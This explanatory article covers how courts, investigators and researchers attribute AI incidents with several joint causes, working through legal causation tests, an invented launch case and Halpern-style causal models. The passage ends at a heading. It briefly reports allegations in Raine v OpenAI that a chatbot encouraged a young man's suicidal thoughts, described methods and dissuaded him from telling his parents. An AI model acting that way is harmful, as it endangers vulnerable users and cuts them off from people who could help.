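# Attributing AI incidents that had several joint causes

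## What joint causation means and why incidents are attributed

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. For example, a driverless car might injure a pedestrian, or a chatbot might give a sick person bad advice. The system's behaviour is usually one factor among several. People designed and tested the system, someone decided when to release it, and the injured person or a bystander may also have contributed. A harm has joint causes when two or more such factors together bring it about. Attribution means deciding which factors count as causes, and sometimes how much each one counts.

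Courts, accident investigators, regulators and the editors of public incident databases all attribute incidents to causes. They use many of the same terms, though not always with the same meanings, and they have different purposes. An investigator trying to prevent another crash has little use for a percentage of blame, but a court dividing damages may need one.

### Incidents, near misses and the parties

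Much subsequent work builds on a definition of AI incidents from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists four kinds of harm that qualify: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Besides breakdowns, the definition covers deliberate misuse, harm from two AI systems acting on each other, and harm from building a system, such as when a developer breaches copyright by training a model on proprietary material.

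A system can work as designed and still be involved in an AI incident. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) explains why the AI Incident Database, a public archive that had collected 6,173 reports by May 2026, chose the word "incident". "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" left out harm that somebody intended, and "vulnerability" and "hazard" did not describe an event.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Schemes classify near misses differently. Perset and Aranda put them in a separate category, AI hazards, while *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats harm events and near misses as two kinds of incident. The AI Incident Database also includes "near harm", but the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires that something outside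 the system stopped the harm. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because then a built-in safeguard worked as intended. Laws that require companies to report incidents set still other boundaries.

Near misses are relevant to causal questions because they can have the same causes as disasters. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* gives an example from aviation, where a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", and a fire that burns crew members while they fight it is an "accident". Both fires could have the same cause.

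Almost every account involves a developer, which built, trained or supplied the AI technology, and a deployer, which chose, operated or authorised it in the real-world setting. For example, a software firm that sells a diagnostic tool is its developer, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. One company is often both. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that a database entry does not mean the AI system was the sole or even the main cause, and that developers, deployers, operators, institutions and users may all share responsibility.

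### Factual causes, contributing factors and root causes

Lawyers in the English-speaking world divide causation into factual cause and scope of liability. A factual cause is a factor that helped bring about the harm, regardless of blame. Courts usually identify one by asking whether the harm would have happened without the factor (the but-for test). Theorists have proposed alternatives, such as the NESS test, for cases where the but-for test gives the wrong answer. Scope of liability, which older texts call proximate or legal cause, is the legal limit on which of the resulting harms someone is liable for.

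Attribution needs a limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out that oxygen in the air over England and the obesity of Henry VIII were both probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, yet few people would list them among its causes. It illustrates a hard question about scope with the criminal case *Regina v. Blaue*, in which a man stabbed a woman who then refused medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that the refusal would kill her. The stabbing clearly helped cause her death. The question of scope is whether the attacker is responsible for the death as well as the wound. Legal theorists still dispute whether such questions depend on facts or on policy.

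Safety investigators use a looser term, "contributing factor". Annex 13, the international standard for air accident investigation, defines it as an action, omission, event or condition whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences milder. A factor can meet that definition without having been necessary to the accident. Under the annex, identifying contributing factors or "causes", a separate term, does not imply fault or liability. The international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA) still wants the word "causes" removed. IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) argues that the media often read only the paragraph under that heading, and that the public then takes a few avoidable errors for the whole explanation. Pilots have an interest in removing the word because the errors are often theirs. But the investigation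 authorities of Australia, Brazil, New Zealand and several other countries have also dropped it or never used it.

A root cause is the underlying factor at which an investigation stops tracing back. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, a handbook on human error, denies that root causes exist. Dekker argues that accidents come from multiple factors, each necessary and only jointly sufficient, so none is more the root cause than the others. Where an investigation stops then depends on who is investigating. An engineer may stop at a missing software check, while a regulator may go on to ask why management never paid for one.

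### One crash, several answers

A crash in San Francisco shows how much an inquiry's purpose can change its answer. On 2 October 2023, according to Local News Matters' *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report about driverless car* (2024), a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless car. The car, which belonged to General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise, ran over her and stopped. Then, without detecting her underneath, it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She survived. Cruise later filed a false report about the crash with the federal road safety regulator.

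Someone who wants to prevent a repeat will focus most on the seconds after the impact. Carrier Management (2024) reported that an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, commissioned by General Motors, found three errors: the car failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and determined its own position incorrectly. Cruise explained that the car had classified a frontal collision as a side impact. These errors, which engineers can correct, caused the car to drive on instead of making an emergency stop. The human driver started the sequence of events but hardly matters for this purpose, because drivers will keep hitting pedestrians and a robotaxi has to handle it when they do.

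*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) separates the causal analysis of one incident from analysis across many, which requires a common set of categories. Most of Exponent's detail about the San Francisco crash is useless for a count. The analyst needs every crash sorted under the same headings, and a slightly crude label that everyone applies the same way is more useful than a subtle one that fits only the San Francisco crash. The analyst also needs a rate, such as crashes per mile, which no single crash can supply. McGregor gives the example of autonomous cars, which are getting safer per mile while companies deploy more of them, so a raw count of crashes cannot show whether the technology is improving.

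If the woman sued for compensation, the hit-and-run driver would again be a central party, alongside Cruise. The court would want to know which injuries came from the first impact, which from the second and which from the dragging, and the defendants might point out that she crossed against the light. Cruise said in its statement that its car "unavoidably" struck her. That claim might save the company a good deal of money in a lawsuit, though it is of little use to engineers working on the pull-over manoeuvre.

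Cruise was punished for something different again. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, announced a criminal charge against the company for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the regulator's investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on trying a case while the defendant keeps to certain terms. The report came after the crash, so a complete list of the causes of the woman's injuries would not include the conduct that Cruise was fined for.

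Even within the law, different purposes call for different notions of cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, legal economists hold that liability exists to give people incentives, so it makes sense for them to count anything that raises the probability of harm as a cause. Theorists of corrective justice hold that whoever culpably harms another person owes that person a remedy, so they need the defendant's act to have actually caused the harm.

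One reporting system also can't easily serve everybody. Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including nuclear power and healthcare, report that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare because the two goals often require opposite designs. People are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. McGregor sees a similar problem for AI companies, whose safety records can be used as evidence in a product liability claim.

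### How factors combine

How hard it is to name the causes depends largely on how the factors combined. In the simplest case, every factor was necessary for the harm. The dragging in San Francisco, for example, would not have happened unless a driver's car had thrown the woman into the robotaxi's lane and the robotaxi's software had misread the collision.

A harm is overdetermined when two or more factors were each enough, given the background conditions, to produce it. The standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have done so. In pre-emption, one fire destroys the house before a second fire, which would also have destroyed it, arrives. Most people, including judges, hold that both merging fires caused the loss and that the late fire did not.

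An omission is a failure to act, such as a nurse's failure to check a dose that a computer proposed. Omissions are troublesome because there are endlessly many of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that the Spanish Armada lost partly because no Martian spaceships came to help it. The law generally holds people liable for an omission only if they had a special duty to act. An act that disables a safeguard is closely related to an omission, as when someone holds back a lifeguard who would have saved a swimmer.

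Some factors only raise the probability of harm, or can't be shown to have done more. For example, someone destroys the life preserver on a seagoing tug, and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns. The crew might not have thrown the preserver in time or far enough to save him, so we can establish only that his chances were worse without it.

### The launch example

An invented case, the launch example, mixes several of these patterns and is small enough to examine exactly. A company brings forward the launch of a medical-advice assistant under commercial pressure (P). Managers overrule a safety team's objection (D, for the dispute). An employee conceals a failed test (M, for misconduct). By stipulation, the harm occurs if P holds together with either D or M, and not otherwise. All three held, and the harm occurred. With H for the harm:

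H = P and (D or M)

Each factor can be present or absent, so there are eight combinations. The harm occurs in three of them: P with D alone, P with M alone, and P with both.

Real inquiries never come with a stipulation like this. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that linking a harm to an AI system means claiming that the harm would not have occurred without the system's behaviour, and that it may be impossible to know whether this is true, however good the records are. The stipulation removes that doubt, so any remaining difficulty comes from the structure of the case, and more evidence would not resolve it.

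D and M are the difficult causes because, given the early launch, either one was enough to produce the harm. The managers can say that the concealed failure would have led to the same harm whatever they had decided, and the employee can say the same about the managers' decision. Both are right. But if we accept both excuses, only the early launch is left to blame, and it would have harmed nobody without at least one of D and M.

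The neat patterns do not quite fit this case either. Dekker's formula makes every factor necessary, but the harm did not require both D and M. The case resembles the two fires if one treats the early launch as background, like the dry timber of the house. But the company chose to launch early, and investigators who treat that choice as background have made an important judgment before they start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "mixed" cases in which any two of three factors suffice, so no single one is necessary. Those cases are close to this one, except that here D and M produce no harm without P. One can also naturally read D and M as acts that disable a safeguard, like holding back the lifeguard, and courts treat such acts less consistently than they treat fires.

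The formula also ignores the character of the three factors. Concealing a failed test is dishonest, so investigators looking for what Dekker calls a bad apple will find the employee first. The managers may have been entitled to overrule the objection. Commercial pressure breaks no rule and is not any one person's doing, yet it is the only one of the three factors present in every combination that ends in harm.

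## Legal tests for whether a factor was a cause

Very few claims over harm from AI have reached the courts, as Mandagere (2026) notes in *You could be liable for not using AI*. Judges will start from tests that earlier courts developed in cases about house fires, factory dust and shooting accidents. These tests cover only factual cause, and courts decide the scope of liability afterwards.

### The but-for test

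The but-for test is the default in American and English law. The American Law Institute, a private body that summarises American law for judges, adopted it in section 26 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which covers civil wrongs, such as negligence, for which the victim can sue. The English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, from the late 1960s, shows that a careless defendant can escape liability under the test. A night watchman was vomiting after drinking tea, and a casualty doctor sent him home without examining him. The man died of arsenic poisoning. His widow lost her claim because the antidote would have come too late even if the doctor had seen him promptly.

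In *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, Weigand (2019), a practising lawyer who defends the but-for test, explains that the court identifies the injury and the wrongful conduct, imagines the conduct corrected just enough to make it lawful, and asks whether the injury would probably still have happened. The size of the correction matters a good deal for AI. If a company wrongfully skipped a safety test, the court imagines that the company ran the test, not that it never built the product. The court then has to work out what the safety test would have shown and what the company would have done about it.

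American critics have complained since the 1920s that the but-for test is guesswork and distracts juries from what actually happened. Weigand replies that people apply the test many times a day without noticing, and that a court looking back at an event has to ask, in some form, what would have happened otherwise.

In the launch example, the early launch (P) is the only but-for cause. Nobody would have been hurt without it, but the harm would still have happened if either the overruled objection (D) or the concealed test failure (M) alone had been absent. This result is odd because the managers' decision would have been a but-for cause if the employee had been honest.

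How much this matters depends on whom the patient sues. If the managers and the employee both work for the company and both fell short of what the law requires, the patient can sue the company for the two wrongs together. The harm would not have happened without them, so the claim passes the but-for test. The test causes problems when the wrongs belong to different defendants. If the person who hid the failed test worked for an outside laboratory, the company and the laboratory could each argue that the other's wrong would have led to the harm anyway. The patient may also have difficulty if only one of the acts was wrongful. Suppose the managers had good reasons to overrule the objection. Launching early breaks no rule, so the concealment is the only wrong, and correcting it alone would not have prevented the harm. The patient may then lose against everyone.

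### Substantial factor and the merging fires

A landowner faced much the same difficulty in the Minnesota Supreme Court case *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co* (1920). According to LexPlug's summary, a fire started in a peat bog near the property during the severe drought of 1918, and the landowner blamed one of the railway's locomotives. The fire merged with others of unknown or natural origin that were burning to the west, and together they destroyed the property. The other fires might well have destroyed it alone. The court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a "material and substantial factor" in the loss. It refused to follow an older Wisconsin decision, under which the railway would not have been liable because nobody was to blame for the other fires.

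In the version of the launch example in which the managers acted reasonably, a court that followed *Anderson* would therefore not excuse the laboratory just because a blameless decision would have led to the same injury.

Weigand traces the phrase "substantial factor" to Jeremiah Smith, who used it in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1911 to argue about scope of liability and did not dispute the but-for test. American courts later applied it to factual causation, and many then used it in any case with several causes or several defendants. Weigand objects that it was never meant for most of those cases. It also gives jurors no procedure to follow, and the torts scholar Dan Dobbs called it "not so much a test as an incantation". Jurors have to decide by feel, and at the same time, whether a factor contributed and how much it mattered.

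California, where many AI companies are based, still uses the "substantial factor" test. The state's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that was more than remote or trivial. Under an optional last sentence, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Judges leave that sentence out in cases like the merging fires, but in most other cases the substantial factor test includes the but-for test.

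In *Raine v OpenAI*, a Californian case that Mandagere described as ongoing in July 2026, the claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to a young man's suicide by encouraging suicidal thoughts, describing methods and dissuading him from telling his parents. OpenAI says the chatbot advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. Nobody can observe what he would have done without the chatbot. A jury could decide whether the chatbot was a "substantial" factor without saying much about that question. This may be easier on the family, but it makes the jury's reasoning hard to check.

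The phrase "substantial factor" doesn't settle the launch example either. Jurors could find all three factors substantial, or they could single out the concealment because it was dishonest and dismiss commercial pressure as ordinary business, which would reverse the but-for result. In 2021, two years after Weigand's article, Massachusetts's highest court dropped the phrase for most negligence cases and returned to the but-for test.

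### NESS and the Third Restatement

Under the NESS test, a factor was a cause if it was necessary to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the core of this idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Richard Wright refined it in a 1985 article and named it after the phrase "necessary element of a sufficient set". In Wright's definition, every condition in the set must have actually held and come before the harm.

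In the launch example, a factor passes the test if it belongs to a set that was enough for the harm and contains nothing superfluous. The set {P, D} qualifies because P and D together produce the harm and neither does so alone. {P, M} qualifies for the same reason, so all three factors are causes. The full set {P, D, M} is also sufficient, but it can't be used to show that D or M was a cause, because the harm would still occur if either one alone were removed.

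The test excludes irrelevant factors. Suppose the company also repainted its offices that week. Adding the repainting to {P, D} still gives a sufficient set, but the repainting is not a cause, because every sufficient set that includes it would be sufficient without it.

A set can still contain many factors that nobody would blame, such as the patient owning a phone. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, deals with this by separating what caused the harm from who is legally responsible and who finally pays. Wright also reports that academics generally accept NESS and that courts increasingly do so once they learn of it. Wright is not a neutral observer of that trend, but the Third Restatement partly supports his account.

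The Third Restatement drops the phrase "substantial factor", and two of its sections give much the same results as NESS. Section 26 is the but-for test, under which P is a cause. Under Section 27, when several acts occur together and each would have been a but-for cause without the others, each is a factual cause. M and D both count because each would have been a but-for cause without the other.

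D would have hurt nobody without the early launch, but it may still qualify as a cause. Under the official commentary (comment f to section 27), an act can qualify even if it needed other conduct to make up a sufficient set. In the commentary's illustration, three people independently lean on a parked car at the edge of a mountain road, and any two of them push hard enough to send it over. All three are causes of the car's destruction, although it would have gone over even if any one of them had not leaned on it.

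Weigand objects that this makes people liable for conduct that was neither necessary for the harm nor enough to produce it. The objection is serious when contributions are tiny, as when one of a thousand households pours a little paint into a river, but another section of the Restatement excludes trivial contributions from the scope of liability. The objection is weaker in the launch example, because removing D and M together would have prevented the harm, and a test that counts neither as a cause overlooks their combined effect.

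### Objections to NESS

Critics have objected to the word "sufficient" because some facts guarantee an outcome without causing it. If a barometer drops only when a storm is coming, the drop guarantees the storm but does not cause it. Wright responds by requiring causal sufficiency, which means that the facts must meet every condition in the "if" part of a causal law and the harm must be the outcome in its "then" part.

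The philosophers Richard Fumerton and Ken Kress replied that this is circular, because it explains causes by appeal to causal laws. Wright claims only to say how to apply general causal knowledge to a single event, not what causation ultimately is. That is probably enough for a court, but the court must already have the general knowledge. In the launch example, the formula H = P and (D or M) supplies that knowledge by stipulation, but nobody has such a formula for a real language model.

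Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, rejects deriving particular causes from general laws. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, responds that Moore relies too much on intuition, specifically his own. The charge may be fair, but much of the NESS test's appeal also comes from intuition, because it gives the intuitive answer about merging fires.

Pre-emption is harder to deal with, as when a fire reaches a house that another fire has already destroyed. A large fire, dry timber and a wind in the right direction seem to form a sufficient set, which would make the late fire a cause. Wright replies that the set is incomplete because the house must also be standing when the fire arrives, and it was not. Critics answer that we only know to add this condition because we already know which fire did the damage, so the test relies on the judgment it was supposed to supply. They have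 a point, although physical evidence will often show which fire came first.

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose the safety team's objection was about wrong doses, and the concealed failure was about dangerous drug combinations. A patient takes a wrong dose in the first week, before anyone asks the assistant about combinations. M now looks like the late fire, and D is the cause. The launch formula stays the same because it leaves out timing and the intermediate steps. Structural models, which represent those steps, can capture the difference, but an investigator would still need logs to know which fault caused the harm.

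It is even harder to tell which factor took effect when the factors are omissions. Suppose a car-hire firm fails to repair a car's brakes, and the driver hits a pedestrian without trying to brake. On Wright's analysis, only the driver's failure was a cause, because the condition of the brakes never mattered. Other scholars think the two failures have the same causal status. The employee in the launch example could use Wright's reasoning to argue that hiding the failed test made no difference, because managers who overruled an outright objection from their own safety team would have ignored the test too. The managers could reply that a failed test would have persuaded them even though an opinion did not. The formula treats D and M as interchangeable, and only evidence about these particular managers could distinguish them.

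Sufficiency is also hard to establish because a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. If P and D only made a dangerous answer more likely, they were not sufficient for it. Wright's general reply is that a probability usually reflects what we do not know. On his view, even with the 60 per cent chance, the full set of conditions for the outcome either was or was not present, and statistics are only evidence of whether it was.

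That reply is debatable in physics, but it suits software fairly well. A model's random choices normally come from a sequence of numbers computed from a starting value. An engineer who has that value, the exact version of the model, its settings and the full input can often get the same answer again, though small variations in the hardware sometimes prevent it. The starting value is therefore one more member of the sufficient set, although it may not have been kept.

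### Rules for when nobody can tell what happened

Often, unlike in the cases so far, the logic is clear but the facts are unknown. When causation may exist but is generally impossible to prove, some courts presume it or make defendants pay in proportion to a statistical probability (Puppe and Wright, 2016). Puppe and Wright call this rough or second-best justice. Courts do not normally apply either approach to defendants who clearly did not cause the harm.

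Consider a patient who fell ill after following an AI assistant's advice and who cannot reconstruct why the assistant gave it.

Material contribution is the oldest of the English rules. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker got a lung disease from silica dust. Some of the dust came from machines whose extraction system the employer had neglected, and some from a process for which no extraction system existed. The worker could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from the neglected machines. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that it was enough for that dust to have contributed materially to the disease.

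The AI patient could use this rule if, for instance, the assistant and a clinic's outdated leaflet both played down a symptom over several weeks and together delayed treatment. The patient would not have to prove that treatment would have come in time without the assistant. They would still have to show that the assistant contributed to the delay, which would require the saved conversations, evidence that they relied on the assistant's answers, and some reason to think that a careful developer's assistant would have answered differently.

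In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had inhaled asbestos while working for several employers in turn and developed mesothelioma, a cancer. Medical experts could not determine which employer's asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held each employer liable for having materially increased the risk.

Under a rule based on risk, the AI patient would not have to explain why the assistant gave one particular answer, but they would need failure rates. Suppose that the assistant, as launched, gives dangerous answers in 3 of every 1,000 conversations, and that a properly tested version would have given them in 2. If proper testing only removes dangerous answers and adds none, one dangerous answer in three is due to the negligence. The patient would fail the ordinary test because they can't show that theirs probably was. Under *Fairchild*, the 50 per cent increase in risk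 might be enough. If the properly tested version would have given dangerous answers in only 1 of every 1,000 conversations, two in three would be due to the negligence, and the patient could try the ordinary test instead.

There are two obstacles to applying *Fairchild* to AI incidents. The first is that many of them look more like *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), where a hospital's excess oxygen was one of five quite different possible causes of a baby's blindness. The House of Lords refused to infer that the oxygen was to blame and ordered a retrial on causation, and *Fairchild* left that decision standing. A sick person who took bad advice from a chatbot, missed an appointment and had a worsening condition anyway is closer to the claimant in *Wilsher*. The second is that *Fairchild* dealt with causes that science could not establish. A developer could reply that its software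 can be run again, so proof is possible, though expensive.

American courts have a different rule when one of several careless people must have caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California fired carelessly in the direction of a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the pellet was not his, and since neither could, both were liable. In an equivalent AI case, two assistants on a patient's phone might each have recommended a similar overdose, and the patient might remember following one of them but not which. The patient would need to show that both developers were negligent and, ordinarily, to sue both. The rule does not help if one of the developers was careful, or in the more common case of a single assistant that may have had no effect at all.

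Market-share liability divides responsibility among companies in an industry when the injured person cannot show which of them made the harmful product. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women developed cancer decades after their mothers had taken DES, a drug that many companies had made to the same formula. The daughters could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. The California Supreme Court allowed them to sue companies that had together supplied a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay according to its market share unless it could show that it had not made the pills.

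Market-share liability was workable for DES because the pills were interchangeable, which most AI products are not. Two assistants may run on different models, and even those that share a model can have different instructions and safeguards. The rule might best fit a group of cheap apps that all run the same unmodified downloadable model and whose makers kept no records. Even then, the claimant would have to show that an app of this type caused the illness. The daughters in *Sindell* could use medical evidence to link their illness to DES. Most American courts have refused to extend the rule much beyond DES.

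### The UK Taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body chaired by one of England's most senior judges, has published a legal statement on how English law would treat such claims. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody intended. The Taskforce consulted on a draft until February 2026 and published the final version on 7 July, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind any court, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts and practitioners have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

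According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the Taskforce thinks the but-for test will usually work because, in many cases, the AI's autonomy has no bearing on what caused the loss. The Taskforce accepts that autonomy and opacity can make it hard to establish why a particular outcome occurred, but thinks this is no more difficult than in other fields.

If a defendant failed to keep a record it should have kept, a court can view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere traces this principle to *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010) and gives the Taskforce's example of an application developer that should have recorded certain inputs. Experts may fill other gaps in the evidence by experiment. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. Where proof is impossible in principle, the Taskforce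 thinks a court might turn to the reasoning in *Fairchild*, though A&O Shearman notes that courts have not yet applied that reasoning outside personal injury.

The final version also added a discussion of material contribution. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes this as a rule for cases where several wrongdoers each contributed to a single harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. The paper says that the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it as a general principle, and that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why it should not apply to AI.

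*New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises the Taskforce's illustration, in which two waste plants, one staffed by people and one using an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. As summarised, the example is puzzling. If neither plant would have crossed the threshold alone, the but-for test already works, because removing either one keeps the river below the limit. The principle is needed when, for example, there are three plants and any two would have been enough to cross the threshold. The legal point still holds, but the example makes the but-for test look more limited than it is.

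It is also unclear how far the principle extends. Mandagere says that it applies only where there are several wrongdoers and the damage would not have occurred without their combined actions. The launch example fits if the company and the outside laboratory were both negligent. If the managers' decision was reasonable, there is only one wrongdoer, and on Mandagere's reading the principle does not help the patient. Yet the employer in *Bonnington* was also the only wrongdoer, and the rest of the dust was not due to anyone's fault. An English court would have to decide whether the principle covers a single wrongdoer, a question that *Anderson* already settles for courts that follow it.

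### Whether existing law is enough

Lawyers who represent claimants have challenged the Taskforce's optimism. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) responded to the draft in APIL's *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). It argued that nobody knows whether courts will apply the doctrines to AI, though it did not argue that the doctrines were wrong. Because of this uncertainty, a law firm that takes such a case runs a large risk, and an injured person may not find a lawyer. APIL gives the example of a fridge that overheats and catches fire after a software update. The owner has the fridge but probably can't get access to the software to look for a defect.

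CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) quotes the chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, as saying in March that it "needs to be easier to legally prove what caused AI harm". The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that AI systems are opaque and that gaps in the law will leave some people without redress. That finding is about regulation as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about causation.

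According to Whittaker, the Taskforce's job is to promote English law for technology, which gives it some reason to find English law adequate. Personal injury lawyers, on the other side, benefit when claims are easier to win, but they would also have to bring these claims, and their account of the costs is credible.

Even the developer of an opaque model may not know why it produced an answer. This damages a claim less than it may seem, because a court mainly needs to know whether a carefully developed version would have answered differently, and experts can test that by running both versions. Causation is easier to test in this respect than in asbestos cases such as *Fairchild*, where nobody could rerun the men's working lives. However, a different answer early in a conversation can change what the user types afterwards, which limits what the test can show. Nor can a simulation show whether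 a particular patient would have followed better advice, though courts have always had to make that kind of judgment about people.

The critics have the stronger argument on the other problem, which is access to evidence. The experiments that the Taskforce has in mind require the model version, its settings and the records of what it did, and the defendant usually holds all of these. The principle in *Keefe* helps claimants only if the defendant's own breach of duty made the case hard to prove. A developer that deleted logs it had no duty to keep may therefore face no legal disadvantage. A clear duty to keep records would probably help claimants more than a new test of causation.

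Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* explains that the Taskforce does not give views on reform, so its statement could not have proposed a reform. The Law Commission, the official body that does give such views, is consulting on product liability until 14 January 2027. A&O Shearman notes that the present no-fault regime generally does not cover AI supplied purely as software or as a service. If Parliament extended the regime to such software on the Commission's recommendation, a claimant would no longer have to show what a more careful developer would have done, but would still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

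## Measuring how much each factor contributed

The legal tests for factual cause give only a yes or a no. In the launch example, all three factors pass the NESS test, although the harm depended more on the early launch (P) than on the overruled objection (D) or the concealed test failure (M). Computer scientists and game theorists have developed measures that quantify such differences.

### Structural models and actual causes

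A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that show how some variables determine others. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes endogenous variables, which the equations determine, from exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. In the launch example, P, D, M and the harm (H) are endogenous, and each equals 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The equation for the harm is H = P and (D or M). The exogenous variables, which set P, D and M to 1, stand for whatever led the company, the managers and the employee to act as they did.

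Each equation works in one direction, like an instruction in a computer program. To see what would have happened without the early launch, we set P to 0, regardless of what normally determines it, and solve the other equations, which gives H = 0. If we instead set H to 0, perhaps because a pharmacist notices the bad advice in time, P stays at 1.

Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, used such models in 2001 to define an actual cause, which is a cause of one particular event. Halpern's modified definition has three conditions:

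1. The proposed cause, which may be one factor or several, actually happened, and so did the harm.
2. The harm disappears if we change the proposed cause, possibly while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the proposed cause meets the first two conditions.

P is a but-for cause, so it passes the test. D and M each fail alone, but changing both removes the harm, so together they are a cause. Halpern calls each member of such a pair "part of a cause".

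Earlier versions of the definition also let the investigator give other variables values they never had. Setting M to 0 makes the harm depend on D, so under those versions D and M each count as a cause. Halpern tightened the rule because it wrongly counted some events as causes. Suppose an assassin decides against poisoning a man's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The earlier versions count the antidote as a cause of the man's survival, because it would have saved him if the coffee had been poisoned.

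Holding variables at their actual values is what allows the definition to deal with pre-emption. Recall the patient who took a wrong dose, the subject of the safety team's objection, before ever asking about drug combinations, the subject of the concealed test. We can add a variable W for harm from a wrong dose and a variable C for harm from a dangerous combination:

W = P and D

C = P and M and not W

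H = W or C

In the actual incident, W was 1 and C was 0. If we hold C at 0 and change D to 0, the harm disappears, so D is a cause by itself. No similar test shows that M is a cause by itself. The words "not W" encode the fact that the wrong dose came first, and we have to get that information from the logs.

### Degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor alone. A factor that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so each voter on the winning side has a degree of responsibility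 of 1.

In the launch example, the harm already depends on P, so k = 0 and P gets 1. The harm would depend on D if M had been absent, so k = 1 and D gets 1/2. M also gets 1/2, because the harm would depend on M if D had been absent. The total is 2, which can exceed 1 because the numbers are not shares of a whole. If a harm had three necessary factors, each would get 1.

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults, since a component with a degree of 1 can cause a failure by itself. The launch example can usefully be read the same way. Cancelling the early launch alone would have prevented the harm, but without cancelling it, the company had to correct two things. Correcting D is still worthwhile, because next time there may be no concealed test.

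The formula is partly a convention. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and considers alternatives, such as using 1/2<sup>k</sup> or giving some variables more weight than others. Using 1/2<sup>k</sup> gives the same results in the launch example, because no factor there needs more than one change. With a third independent lapse, D would get 1/3 under the original formula and 1/4 under 1/2<sup>k</sup>. Halpern also cites experiments in which people's judgments of responsibility depended on both the number of changes needed to make a factor decisive and the number of ways to make it decisive.

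Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame", which is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

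Suppose the managers thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the safety team was right, and did not suspect that anyone had concealed a test. Overruling the team would have a degree of responsibility of 1 if the team was right, because the decision would be decisive, and 0 if the team was wrong. The managers' degree of blame is therefore 0.2. A court might decide that competent managers would have put the chance at 60 per cent, which would raise the figure to 0.6.

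Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, so even this number does not measure moral blame. An employee who hid the test to protect a frightened colleague would get the same number as one who hid it for a bonus.

### Shapley shares

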